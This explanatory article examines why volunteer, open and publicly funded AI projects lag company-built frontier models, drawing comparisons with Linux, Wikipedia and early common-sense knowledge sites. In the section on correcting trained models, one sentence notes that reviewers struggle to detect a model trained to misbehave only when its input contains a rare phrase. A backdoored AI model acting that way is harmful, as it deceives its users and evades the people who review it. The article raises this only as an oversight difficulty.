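# Why open, volunteer and public-data projects have trailed large companies in building advanced AI

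## What open, public and distributed mean in AI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Since the late 1990s, volunteers, universities and non-profit institutes have tried to build towards it in the open, using knowledge typed in by the public, computers lent by their owners, code anyone may read and text anyone may copy. The most capable systems have come from a few companies with very large computing budgets. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are currently language models or descendants of them. A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. The program is of little use without the weights, and anyone who has both can run the model.

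People outside the big companies describe their projects as open, public, distributed or community-built, and the meanings of these terms overlap. The terms cover at least five arrangements: open code, open weights, open data, distributed labour and distributed computing. A project can have one of these and little or nothing of the rest.

### Five arrangements behind the words

Open code means that anyone may read, change and reuse the program. A product with open code can still disclose very little about the AI models behind it. Proton, a European company that sells privacy-focused internet services, advertised its chat assistant Lumo in 2025 as fully open source, yet Dingemanse (2025) found that the company left users to guess which language models Lumo ran on. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that ranks models by how much their makers disclose, lists Lumo last.

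An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta released Llama 3 this way, in sizes up to 405 billion parameters, but kept back the text behind it, some 15 trillion tokens by the count in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training methods. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.)

Open data is training material that anyone may copy. FineWeb, a text dataset described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), holds 15 trillion tokens filtered from 96 web snapshots taken by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages. The dataset does not include a model. Both volunteer groups and companies that publish nothing can train on it.

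Distributed labour means that many people each supply a small part of the work. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori from recordings that Māori communities contributed. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the licence keeps those recordings with the communities, so the data is deliberately not open to everyone even though the labour is shared.

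Distributed computing spreads one training run over machines in different places. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 Nvidia H100 processors at once, in five countries on three continents. The machines can also belong to a single company, as when Microsoft and Google link their own giant data centres so that one run can span several of them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) treats this as a different undertaking from strangers pooling spare machines. Pooled runs also differ in who may join. INTELLECT-1 was open only to approved participants, whereas *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a permissionless run, which anyone with suitable hardware may join.

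A project can combine open code, public data and distributed training without giving contributors the full model. The company Pluralis Research published the code for its model Pluralis-8B, trained it on public data and let outsiders connect 330 machines, or nodes, over forty days in May and June 2026. The design gives each participant only a slice of the weights, so that no contributor can take the whole model and its value stays inside the network. Pluralis itself held every part, because it ran the slices at both ends of the model, kept four of its own machines on each slice in between and stored the saved copies.

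K2 Horizon is open but not distributed. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, announced it as a family of six fully open models, released with their weights, training data and training code. The largest has 375 billion parameters. Employees of a university institute with offices in three cities built the models, and MBZUAI mentions no volunteers or donated machines in the announcement. "Public" is also ambiguous, since it can describe who may use a thing or who paid for it. The model in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* is public in both senses, because it is fully open and two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre built it on public supercomputers.

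### How developers make a language model

The work has four stages, and each uses up something different.

The first stage is collecting data. Most of the text comes from the web, and much of the effort goes into filtering it. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb used to train Pluralis-8B, keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, chosen for educational content. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in the United States, gathered a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens for its fully open model Olmo 3 and trained on fewer than 6 trillion, according to the summary in labindex's *OLMo 3*. This stage requires other people's writing, storage, engineers' time and some tolerance for legal risk.

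In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. It takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (the forward pass). The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then works back through the model to find how each weight should change to improve the prediction (the backward pass). These changes make up the gradient. The program adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch of text. Pluralis-8B was trained for about 60,000 such steps of about 8.4 million tokens each. Pre-training takes a lot of processor time, and Meta used about 16,000 H100 GPUs for the largest Llama 3.

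A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, so it is not much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, first with chosen examples of good answers and then with graded tasks. For each task, the model writes many attempts, a program scores them against each other, and training makes the better ones more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers and more computing, with more processor time used to generate the attempts than to train on them. According to Data Phoenix, Ai2 produced Olmo 3.1 by continuing this kind of training for 21 more days on 224 processors, which comes to roughly 113,000 processor-hours. The model gained over 20 points on a test of following instructions.

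Deployment, finally, means running the finished model for its users, which costs money for as long as anyone uses it. Anyone may download the weights of the largest K2 Horizon model, but IFM's download page, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, recommends running it on a server with eight Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, which most people do not own.

### Estimating the arithmetic

A short rule gives the amount of computing that pre-training needs. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass, which adds four. Hence:

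training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens:

6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP over the whole run, about a fifth more than the rule's estimate. Part of the difference is probably that the rule counts only arithmetic involving weights, which leaves out comparing the tokens in a passage with one another. The error matters little here because the projects being compared differ by factors of a hundred or a thousand. For the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the same rule gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 1,400 times its estimate for Pluralis-8B, even though Meta's model is about two years older.

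Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the rule counts only the parameters in use. K2 Horizon's largest model, for example, stores 375 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token. The rule covers only training on existing text. Post-training on graded tasks takes additional compute because the model has to generate its attempts before they can be graded.

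### The Open Source AI Definition

For ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning. The licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the program, and the source code comes with it in the form a programmer would want for making changes. That form is much less obvious for a language model, because no programmer wrote the weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the software definition, published its answer in October 2024 as version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition.

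The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* carries over from open-source software the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. Developers must release the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information". This must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release all the data itself. According to the definition's answers to common questions, they must share whatever data they legally can, say where others can find or buy the rest, and describe in detail anything they cannot share, such as medical records.

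That allowance drew objections at once. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed the document but called the question of data sharing contentious. Critics say nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without all the data. The Open Source Initiative replies that many laws permit training on a text while restricting its redistribution, so a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to models trained only on open data, which it expects to be a tiny niche. The reply is reasonable on the law, but in practice a small group with an exact description of a data set may still have to collect the whole thing again.

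Even with the allowance, most models that people call open fall short. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, all from companies, failed because they lacked required components or came with incompatible terms. The position had hardly changed by August 2026, when Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier Mozilla report carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but the initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that such a licence does not mean the model meets the definition. The licence can cover the weights while the data and training code stay private.

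Openness also comes in degrees. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores models on an 18-point scale and converts the result to a score out of 100. A model released with unrestricted weights and no other disclosures would earn 6 points, or 33 out of 100. Olmo 3, Apertus and K2 Think V2 share the top score of 89, each losing two points because of the licences of their training data.

Developers who intend to publish everything often release it in stages. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released its model Prelude 9B in December 2026 with weights, code, logs and the data from the main training phase, but the data from the final phase was still in preparation, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). MBZUAI announced that it was releasing K2 Horizon's data and code with the weights, but the download page for the largest model listed them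 as coming later.

### Two gaps to explain

Open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than fully open ones. In September 2026 Mozilla put the lag of open-weight models, nearly all of them made by companies, at about four months. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. In April 2026 the leading closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60 on it and the best open-weight models scored 54, according to the firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Ai2's strongest fully open model, released in December 2025, scores about 14 in the catalogue entry *Olmo 3.1 32B Think*, which draws on Artificial Analysis data. Olmo is far smaller than the other models, and that difference in size is part of what needs explaining.

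K2 Horizon has since narrowed the gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, IFM reports 70.2 per cent for its largest model. Mozilla reports 88.3 per cent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 88.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Training runs on pooled machines are further behind, at least in scale. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the biggest models.

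So there are two questions about why open AI trails, one for each gap. Moonshot publishes its weights and stays close to the frontier, so publishing weights cannot be what holds volunteer-run and fully open projects so far back. A company publishes weights after it has paid to make the model. The causes of the larger gap must lie earlier, in how the model is made: how far the work can be divided among many people, who owns the computers and how quickly those computers can exchange results, what data a project may use if it intends to publish that data, and who pays and directs the staff. The smaller gap, of a few months, is between two companies, Moonshot and OpenAI. Explaining it means asking what the leading companies have that their rivals lack, and why a company would give away a model that cost so much to make.

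## Why volunteers could build Linux and Wikipedia, and where model training differs

Thousands of people, most of whom have never met, built Linux and Wikipedia. Linux is a kernel, the core program that lets an operating system's other software use the hardware, and it runs most web servers and every Android phone. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki and accepted improvements from anyone who sent them. Wikipedia has let visitors edit its pages since January 2001, and its English edition has more than seven million articles. Volunteers have not built a frontier model, in large part because the work of training one divides differently.

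### What peer production needs

Raymond (1997), a programmer, wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that he was surprised Linux worked at all. Fred Brooks, a former IBM manager, had warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because everyone has to coordinate with everyone else. N programmers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten programmers form 45. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, reported 3,021 contributors to the October 2026 version, who would form about 4.6 million pairs.

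Raymond argued that most of these people never need to talk to each other. A typical open project has a core of one to three developers and a much larger ring of people who test the program, report faults and send corrections. People in the ring deal only with the core, so the number of connections grows roughly in line with the number of people. This arrangement suits finding faults especially well, because hundreds of users run the program in different ways and any given fault is likely to be easy for one of them to find. Raymond's slogan for this was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He tried the method on fetchmail, a program for collecting email, and about 800 people had contributed to it by 2000. One project run by the theory's own author is weak evidence, but Linux has kept growing in the nearly thirty years since he proposed the theory.

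Raymond observed that users who can read the source code may point to the faulty line, while others report only symptoms and often leave out what a developer would need to reproduce them. He also thought that a crowd could not start a project from nothing, because volunteers need a program that already runs, however badly, before they can test and improve it. Torvalds began with ideas and code from Minix, a small teaching system, and Raymond took over somebody else's mail program.

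In *Coase’s Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, Benkler (2002) named peer production and developed a general theory of it from the experience of free software. Economists had explained why people organise some work through markets and some through firms, but Linux relied on neither prices nor managers. Benkler, a law professor, argued that people often know better than any manager what they are good at, and that letting them choose their own tasks makes use of that knowledge. For example, tens of thousands of volunteers had marked craters on maps of Mars, five minutes at a time, doing work that would normally go to full-time scientists.

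The theory sets three conditions. The work must be modular, meaning that people can produce pieces of it independently and at different times. Most of the pieces must be small, because fewer people will contribute if the smallest useful contribution takes a lot of work. Integration must also take little effort, and this includes both fitting the pieces together and keeping out incompetent or malicious contributions. If a project meets these conditions, its total size matters little. A job of 5,000 hours comes to ten minutes each for 30,000 people, and few people need to be paid for ten minutes of work. Benkler expected novels to be hard to produce this way, because readers want a whole book to be coherent.

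Wikipedia meets all three conditions. Each article has a separate page, an edit can be as small as a comma, and the site stores every earlier version, so anyone can undo a bad change in seconds. Integrating contributions took much more work at its predecessor, Nupedia, which the same founders started in 2000. Nupedia put every article through seven stages of expert review and approved about twenty in its first year. Wikipedia dropped the advance review and had nearly twenty thousand articles after its first year. Review was clearly a large cause of the difference, though the two projects also differed in whom they invited to write.

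Benkler and Raymond also assumed cheap equipment. Benkler pointed out that the need for printing presses and broadcasting stations had kept cultural production in the hands of people with capital for 150 years, until personal computers became cheap and common. He thought peer production does best when human creativity is the main thing in short supply, and he did not expect it to replace firms or to be more efficient everywhere. Raymond similarly thought that open projects almost never failed for lack of machines.

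Lerner and Tirole (2002) argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that career benefits explain much of why programmers contribute. Published code carries its author's name, and employers can inspect it. The incentive is stronger when the work is easy to see and reveals more about talent. Among contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002, higher rank within the project was associated with wages 13 to 27 per cent higher. That fits the theory, although able programmers might have earned more anyway. Benkler put more weight on enjoyment and standing among peers, and noted that payment can undermine these motives. For example, a rich person might serve lunch at a soup kitchen for nothing but would not take the job for a wage.

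### A patch on its way into Linux

BayLibre, a company that writes software for embedded devices, contributed 22 changes to Linux 7.1. In one, its engineer David Lechner tidied the driver for the ADS7950, a Texas Instruments chip that converts voltages into numbers. He removed a lookup table and had the driver refer to the data directly.

A contributor starts a change like this on their own computer, with a free copy of the source code. The kernel has about 19 million lines of C, but the driver for this chip is in its own file, so a programmer can work on it while knowing little about the rest. A laptop can rebuild the driver quickly, and testing it requires the chip and a circuit board. The contributor then creates a patch, a short text listing the lines to remove and add, and emails it to the people who maintain that part of the kernel.

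Linux reviewers often ask for another version of a patch. In the year to March 2026, a single networking patch went through 1.48 versions on average, and a set of related patches went through 2.41, according to the networking developers' mailing list statistics (netdev, 2026). The list carried about 95,000 messages that year, roughly ten for each of the approximately 9,000 changes its maintainers accepted.

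A maintainer who is satisfied with the patch signs it and adds it to a collection for that part of the kernel. In Linux 6.19, 56 per cent of changes carried a reviewer's name and 10 per cent a tester's (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). The collections are then combined in a trial version called linux-next, where clashes between patches show up early. Torvalds takes changes into the main kernel during a merge window of about two weeks. The window for 7.1 opened on 12 April 2026, and four days later 3,855 changes were already in (Corbet, 2026, *The first half of the 7.1 merge window*). After the window closes, Torvalds accepts mainly corrections while people test the result on their own machines. Linux 7.1 came out on 14 June, nine weeks after the window opened. If Lechner's patch had caused trouble, Torvalds could have removed those few lines and kept the thousands of other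 changes.

Integration is now under strain. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 networking patches merged for the next release looked like low-priority work done with AI, Vaughan-Nichols reported. The maintainers also use AI models to help with review, but Kicinski still described them as "completely overwhelmed". The effort needed to write a patch has fallen much faster than the effort needed to check one. The release still arrived on schedule.

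### A correction to a trained model

Suppose a volunteer finds that an open-weight model gets the rules of cricket wrong. The volunteer can download the weights as freely as Lechner could download the driver, but the file contains billions of numbers, and no line in it is about cricket. Training spreads what a model has learned across many weights, and each weight also affects predictions on other subjects.

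Researchers can sometimes alter a single fact in a trained model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) changed one layer of a model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their method depends on facts that simply state something about a subject, so it doesn't help with a skill such as checking a proof.

The practical remedy is to train the model further on examples about cricket. This may slightly change a very large number of weights, and a reviewer who compares the old and new files learns almost nothing from the differences. The reviewer has to test the new model on cricket and on much else, because training on one subject can make a model worse at others. So people who have the weights, much like Raymond's users without source code, can describe what went wrong but cannot point to the cause. For the same reason, reviewers have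 trouble catching sabotage, such as a model trained to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase.

Meanwhile a second volunteer has improved the model's chemistry. Two patches to different Linux drivers usually work together, but two sets of changes to the same weights may not, because the weights in successive layers multiply one another. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Both weights start at 1, and the right answer is four times the input. One volunteer fixes the model by raising the first weight to 4, and the other by raising the second to 4. Each version now gives the right answer, but a model with both changes multiplies by 16, which is further from the right answer than the original was. Averaging the two versions' weights gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which is also wrong.

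Models trained from different random starting points are even harder to combine. The units inside a network have no fixed order, so the fifth unit in one model may do the same job as the ninetieth in another. Averaging such models weight by weight therefore mixes unrelated numbers.

Large training runs combine the work of many machines, but the machines must coordinate often. In the standard method, every machine starts each step with the same weights and calculates a gradient from its own batch of text. The training program averages the gradients, and every machine takes the same small step. The steps must be small because a gradient is accurate only near the weights used to calculate it, so a run needs tens of thousands of steps. The work can be divided, but it is not modular in Benkler's sense, because nobody can work on one piece alone for a month and submit it when it is ready. Newer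 methods let machines work alone for minutes or hours between exchanges, but not for months. How well these methods work depends on communication, which a later section covers.

A volunteer might try to improve the training code or the choice of training text instead of the weights. People can read these, and a change may be one line long. To find out whether it helps, however, somebody has to train one model with it and one without, and a result from small models does not always hold for large ones. A kernel maintainer can decide on most patches by reading them and running some quick tests, whereas the developers of a large model may need a substantial computing budget to evaluate a single change.

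### Companies pay for most of Linux

Volunteers no longer write most of Linux, which weakens the comparison. Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026) attributes 4.2 per cent of the changes in that version to developers known to have no employer, and another 11.7 per cent to developers whose employer Corbet could not establish. Even if all the unidentified developers were volunteers, company employees and consultants wrote about 84 per cent. Intel's staff contributed 10.8 per cent, Google's 7.5 and AMD's 6.6.

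Companies also employ most of the maintainers who decide which changes go into Linux. Corbet found that in Linux 6.19, Meta's employees wrote only 2.6 per cent of the changes but supplied 11.8 per cent of the signatures that maintainers add to other people's patches, the most of any company. Maintainers with no employer supplied 1.6 per cent of these signatures.

Money is part of the difference between Linux and open AI projects, since volunteers alone would probably not keep up with some 14,000 changes to Linux every nine or ten weeks. But companies fund Linux by each paying for the work they need, which is possible only because the work can be divided. The 225 known employers behind Linux 7.0 include direct competitors, and none of them supplied more than about a ninth of the changes. Intel pays engineers to make Linux run well on its processors, AMD does the same for its own, and each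 receives everyone else's work free. A company cannot pay for only the part of a pre-trained model that concerns its own business, because that part does not exist until the whole model does. It can put money into a joint project, but then the participants have to agree on one model and one budget.

Work divided into separate pieces also survives when contributors leave, as many do. Corbet followed 5,424 developers who first contributed to Linux between early 2019 and mid-2022. He found that 36 per cent never contributed to a second release, and just under 20 per cent were still contributing in 2025. Linux still benefits from people who contribute only once, because a sound patch keeps working after its author stops contributing.

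### Where outsiders do improve models

Much of the work around models is ordinary software development, which volunteers do well. Llama.cpp, a program that the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023, runs language models on laptops and phones, and hundreds of people have added support for new chips and models. Tests of what models can do are even easier to split up, because each is a separate task with its own questions and scoring. EleutherAI, a research group started by online volunteers, maintains a widely used collection of these tests, and outsiders add tasks to it. People also collect facts and example conversations for models to learn from, with mixed results that the next section describes.

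Outsiders can work on the weights too, once somebody else has paid for the pre-training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. A method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, makes this much cheaper. It leaves the original weights fixed. Beside a large table of weights, W, it adds two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape:

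adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W, and the volunteer has to train and share only these. For a small model, one person can do this on a single graphics card, and other people can use the resulting adapter or ignore it. An adapter is much closer to a Linux patch than anything in pre-training is, although nobody can review it by reading it. It also suits the motive that Lerner and Tirole described, because the maker publishes it under their own name and it displays much more skill than lending a processor to a large training run.

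Hobbyists also merge several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. This can work, despite the two-weight example, because the models share a starting point and have not moved far from it, so the effects of small changes nearly add up. If each weight in the two-weight model rises from 1 to 1.1, the product is 1.21, very close to the 1.2 you would get by adding the two changes separately. In *Model Soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged models fine-tuned from the same start with different settings, and often got higher accuracy than from the best single model. Merging becomes less reliable as the models move further apart, particularly where fine-tuning has changed the same weights in opposite directions. It is a good way to combine modest improvements to an existing model.

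### The "no moat" memo

In the spring of 2023, open-source AI development was moving so fast that some people inside the large companies expected it to overtake them. Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, argued in an internal memo that open-source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI while the two companies watched each other. The memo leaked that May under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", a moat being a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

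Sernau's evidence was what had happened since March, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA models leaked. In Raymond's terms, volunteers now had a program that ran. Within weeks, people had LLaMA working on a phone, and small groups had fine-tuned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars or less. Sernau thought quick, cheap experiments on small models would beat slow work on giant ones. He also expected improvements from fine-tuning to accumulate. One group could add dialogue, another reasoning, and another tool use, keeping the model up to date without anyone paying for another full training run. He predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

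Parts of this held up well. Open-weight models came within a few months of closed ones, and small models that people adapt and run on their own machines became common. Sernau had urged Google to publish small models of its own, which it began doing with Gemma in February 2024.

Nearly all the strong open models come from companies that pre-train their own, such as Moonshot, contrary to the prediction. Small models have not made giant ones unnecessary either. The largest of the leaked LLaMA models had 65 billion parameters, and Meta's largest model the following year had about six times as many. Customers also still pay for closed models, partly because a few months' lead is worth money to them and partly because they are buying a service that somebody else runs.

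The cheap chatbots were weaker evidence than they first seemed, because several had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters the same way and tested them more closely. Human raters liked these models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models had improved little over the ones they started from, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's style much more than its abilities, and the researchers concluded that better pre-trained models would help more than further imitation.

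Of Sernau's ideas, endless accumulation would have made models most like Linux, but it has held up worst. Developers who want a much stronger general model still pre-train a new one, as Meta did for Llama 2 and again for Llama 3. An adapter is a set of changes to one model's weights, so it does not normally fit the new model, and its maker has to train another. A Linux driver, by contrast, usually works with the next release after small repairs.

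## Collecting knowledge and code from volunteers

Around 2000, several groups thought they could build general intelligence by dividing the work among volunteers. Most of them asked the public for everyday facts, one sentence at a time. A fact takes seconds to type and makes sense on its own, so this work suited peer production far better than training a model does.

They wanted the facts that AI researchers call common sense, which nearly everyone knows and hardly anyone explains, such as that lemons are sour or that forgetting someone's birthday may hurt their feelings. Computers lacked this knowledge, and many researchers thought that was why a program could play good chess but could not follow a children's story. *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004) reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, once estimated that common sense amounts to 30 or 60 million facts.

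### Open Mind Common Sense and ConceptNet

Push Singh, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, began work on the website Open Mind Common Sense with Minsky and others in September 1999, and it opened to the public a year later. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) describes about 25 activities, each meant to collect one kind of knowledge. Some asked visitors to complete a sentence, such as "A hammer is for". Others asked them to describe a photograph or explain a story. After reading that Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, visitors wrote that Bob wanted to feel better, that people with colds sneeze and that a stethoscope is a piece of medical equipment.

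Singh considered collecting the facts in the formal language of Cyc, a private project that paid specialists to write common sense as logic. He chose plain English because he did not expect ordinary visitors to learn a logical language and its huge vocabulary. Fill-in-the-blank answers were easier for a program to analyse, but he also kept the open-ended activities because he did not want to collect only the kinds of knowledge he had thought of himself. This made the results harder to use. About a third of what people typed fitted none of the roughly 90 patterns he used to sort it.

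By August 2002 the site had collected 456,195 items from 9,296 people, an average of 49 each. In the spring of 2005 Singh reported 750,000 facts from 15,000 people, and the English collection had passed a million by the time the project ended in 2016. The published number of contributors was still "over 15,000" then, which suggests few new people joined after the first five years.

The quality was fairly good for a site that anyone could use. The project had human judges rate a sample of the early statements from 1 to 5. Vanderwende (2005), in *Volunteers Created the Web*, reports that 19.6 per cent of the statements tested were too garbled or nonstandard to keep. The rest averaged 4.28 for truth and 4.55 for making sense, but only 3.26 for generality, probably in part because people also typed in specific facts, such as that Eritrea is in Africa.

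Getting a program to reason with the facts was harder. Singh built a search engine that turned the query "my cat is sick" into a search for "call a veterinarian". The program reasoned that a cat is a pet, that people care about their pets, that the user therefore wanted the cat to be healthy, and that a veterinarian could treat it. This took six background facts and eight rules for combining sentences. Volunteers could easily have supplied the facts, but Singh wrote the rules, and they were narrow. The rule that produced the advice could only lead to calling somebody, so a problem with a different kind of solution would have needed another rule.

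ConceptNet made the sentences easier for other programs to use. Liu and Singh's software matched each sentence against a set of patterns, so that "A knife is used for cutting" became two nodes, "knife" and "cutting", joined by a link labelled UsedFor. From 700,000 sentences it produced a network of 300,000 nodes and 1.6 million links of twenty kinds. About 1.25 million of the links recorded only that two ideas were related, while the other 350,000 or so recorded a specific relationship such as cause, place or purpose.

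A program could follow these links from the words in a text to guess its topic or mood. For example, a person who gets fired may have no money, and people need money for food and shelter, so "I got fired today" is probably bad news even though none of its words is gloomy. MIT students built many small applications this way, often within a single term. But the network did not distinguish between the senses of a word, and Liu and Singh recommended Cyc over ConceptNet for careful deduction.

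### Mindpixel and the problem of checking

Chris McKinstry, who had worked as a telescope operator in Chile, opened a site called Mindpixel in 2000 with a stricter procedure. Contributors wrote statements meant to be plainly true or false, and 20 other people judged each one without knowing who wrote it. Before submitting a statement, a contributor had to judge 20 by other people. Those who kept disagreeing with the majority lost status, and the site eventually shut them out. McKinstry hoped to train a neural network on the results and promised contributors shares in whatever the collection turned out to be worth.

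Mindpixel had 1.4 million statements by January 2004. If 20 people had judged each one, participants had made 28 million judgements. The procedure was good at removing vandalism, but it also penalised anyone who knew that a popular belief was false. It produced only one number for each statement, the share of people who thought it true, and no information about how the statement related to any other.

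All such sites had trouble checking contributions, because they collected things their databases did not already contain. Chklovski (2005) pointed out in *1001 Paraphrases* that a statement only one person has entered may be wrong or just unusual. Rewards made the problem worse. One site gave prizes for the most contributions, and a participant asked the organisers to delete his entries because his little brother had used the account to type in rubbish. On another site, people raised their scores by pressing the browser's back button and repeatedly resubmitting the same answers.

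Chklovski's remedy was a game in which players guessed partly hidden phrases and scored best by guessing sincerely. About 1,300 people visited over fifteen months and left 20,944 entries, of which only 0.12 per cent were nonsense and 0.23 per cent contained swear words. Bad contributions were therefore manageable, but the game collected little data.

These projects also depended heavily on one or two people. Mindpixel lost its free server in September 2005, and McKinstry died the following January while rewriting the system. Singh died a month later. Open Mind Common Sense continued under Catherine Havasi, another of its founders. It had always let people download its data, so later versions of ConceptNet could build on that data. Little came of Mindpixel's collection beyond a psychology experiment that used a small selection of the statements.

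### The web as volunteered knowledge

A million statements of about ten tokens each make 10 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion:

(14.8 × 10^12) / (10 × 10^6) = 1.48 million

The model's training text was about one and a half million times as long as everything the volunteers had typed. If each person typed 49 statements, it would take about 30 billion people to type that much, nearly four times the world's population.

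Comparing the two by length exaggerates the difference, because the volunteers typed only common sense, while most web pages are about something else. By Minsky's lower estimate, 30 million facts would have been enough, and about 600,000 people could have supplied them at the same rate, which is a large number of volunteers but not an impossible one. Even with a complete list, somebody would still have had to write the rules for applying it.

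Liu and Singh had a good reason to ask people directly. Writers leave out what their readers already know, so common sense should be missing from ordinary text, however much of it is collected. Vanderwende, a researcher at Microsoft, thought that people constantly reveal common sense without meaning to. Someone who writes that the bat is the only mammal that can truly fly also implies that most mammals cannot. A web page about a nasty burn that "luckily didn't leave a scar" implies that burns often leave scars. She proposed treating people who write web pages as volunteers who had already contributed.

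Her program looked for grammatical clues of this kind. Given a sentence saying that the ancient Egyptians knew snake bites could cause serious illness, it produced the statement that snake bites can cause serious illness. She had not yet collected web pages in bulk, so she ran a small test on two dictionaries. One judge rated 300 of the results using Open Mind's scheme and threw out 26 per cent. The rest scored higher than the volunteers' statements for truth (4.83), which is unsurprising for text taken from dictionaries, but lower for generality (2.4). Typical results were "Some birds walk in the water" and the less useful "Some people stay away".

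Vanderwende also used the web to find out which facts matter most. In January 2005, 14 per cent of the pages that Google found for "bird" also contained "fly", compared with 3 per cent for "swim" and 0.2 per cent for "molt". A list of volunteered facts gives all three equal weight. It can also give prominence to odd facts, such as one Open Mind contributor's statement that the purpose of rope is to hang people. Vanderwende suggested that volunteers concentrate on what writers seldom state, especially cause and effect.

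Harvesting knowledge from text overtook asking volunteers for it because researchers found a way to learn from text without volunteers or hand-written patterns. A program that learns to predict words has to pick up some everyday knowledge to do it well. After "she left the ice cream in the sun and it", the word "melted" is a good guess, and a model can learn this from many stories about ice cream even if none of them states the general rule. It also learns when the fact applies and how people talk about it, which the rules in Singh's search engine had to spell out case by case. People also write web pages for their own reasons, so nobody has to recruit them or keep them interested. This approach led to the large web datasets covered in a later section.

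ConceptNet itself changed in the same direction. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million links, of which 18.1 million came from Wiktionary. Volunteers write Wiktionary too, but as a dictionary for people to read. Speer and colleagues combined the network with word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. One set of vectors came from 100 billion words of news and another from 840 billion words of web text. Their method used the collected facts to correct the vectors, moving each word's vector part of the way towards those of its neighbours in ConceptNet. The facts still helped, since the combination did better than either source alone at judging which words are related. It also correctly answered 56.1 per cent of a set of analogy questions from American college entrance tests, slightly below the average for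 people taking them.

Two years later, *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) described a program that did not use the collected facts. It was tested on questions about what a pronoun refers to. For example, if the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? The program put each candidate in place of the pronoun and chose the sentence that a group of language models rated as more probable. It got 63.7 per cent right, compared with 52.8 per cent for the best earlier system, which drew on knowledge bases, and 50 per cent for guessing. By 2020, larger models with extra training on similar puzzles were getting about 90 per cent.

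Some researchers still want a collection of statements that people have checked one by one. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that language models have gaps in their knowledge and that spotting false information still depends heavily on human experts. Such a collection could well help with that, whether or not it leads to general intelligence.

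### OpenCog and Hyperon

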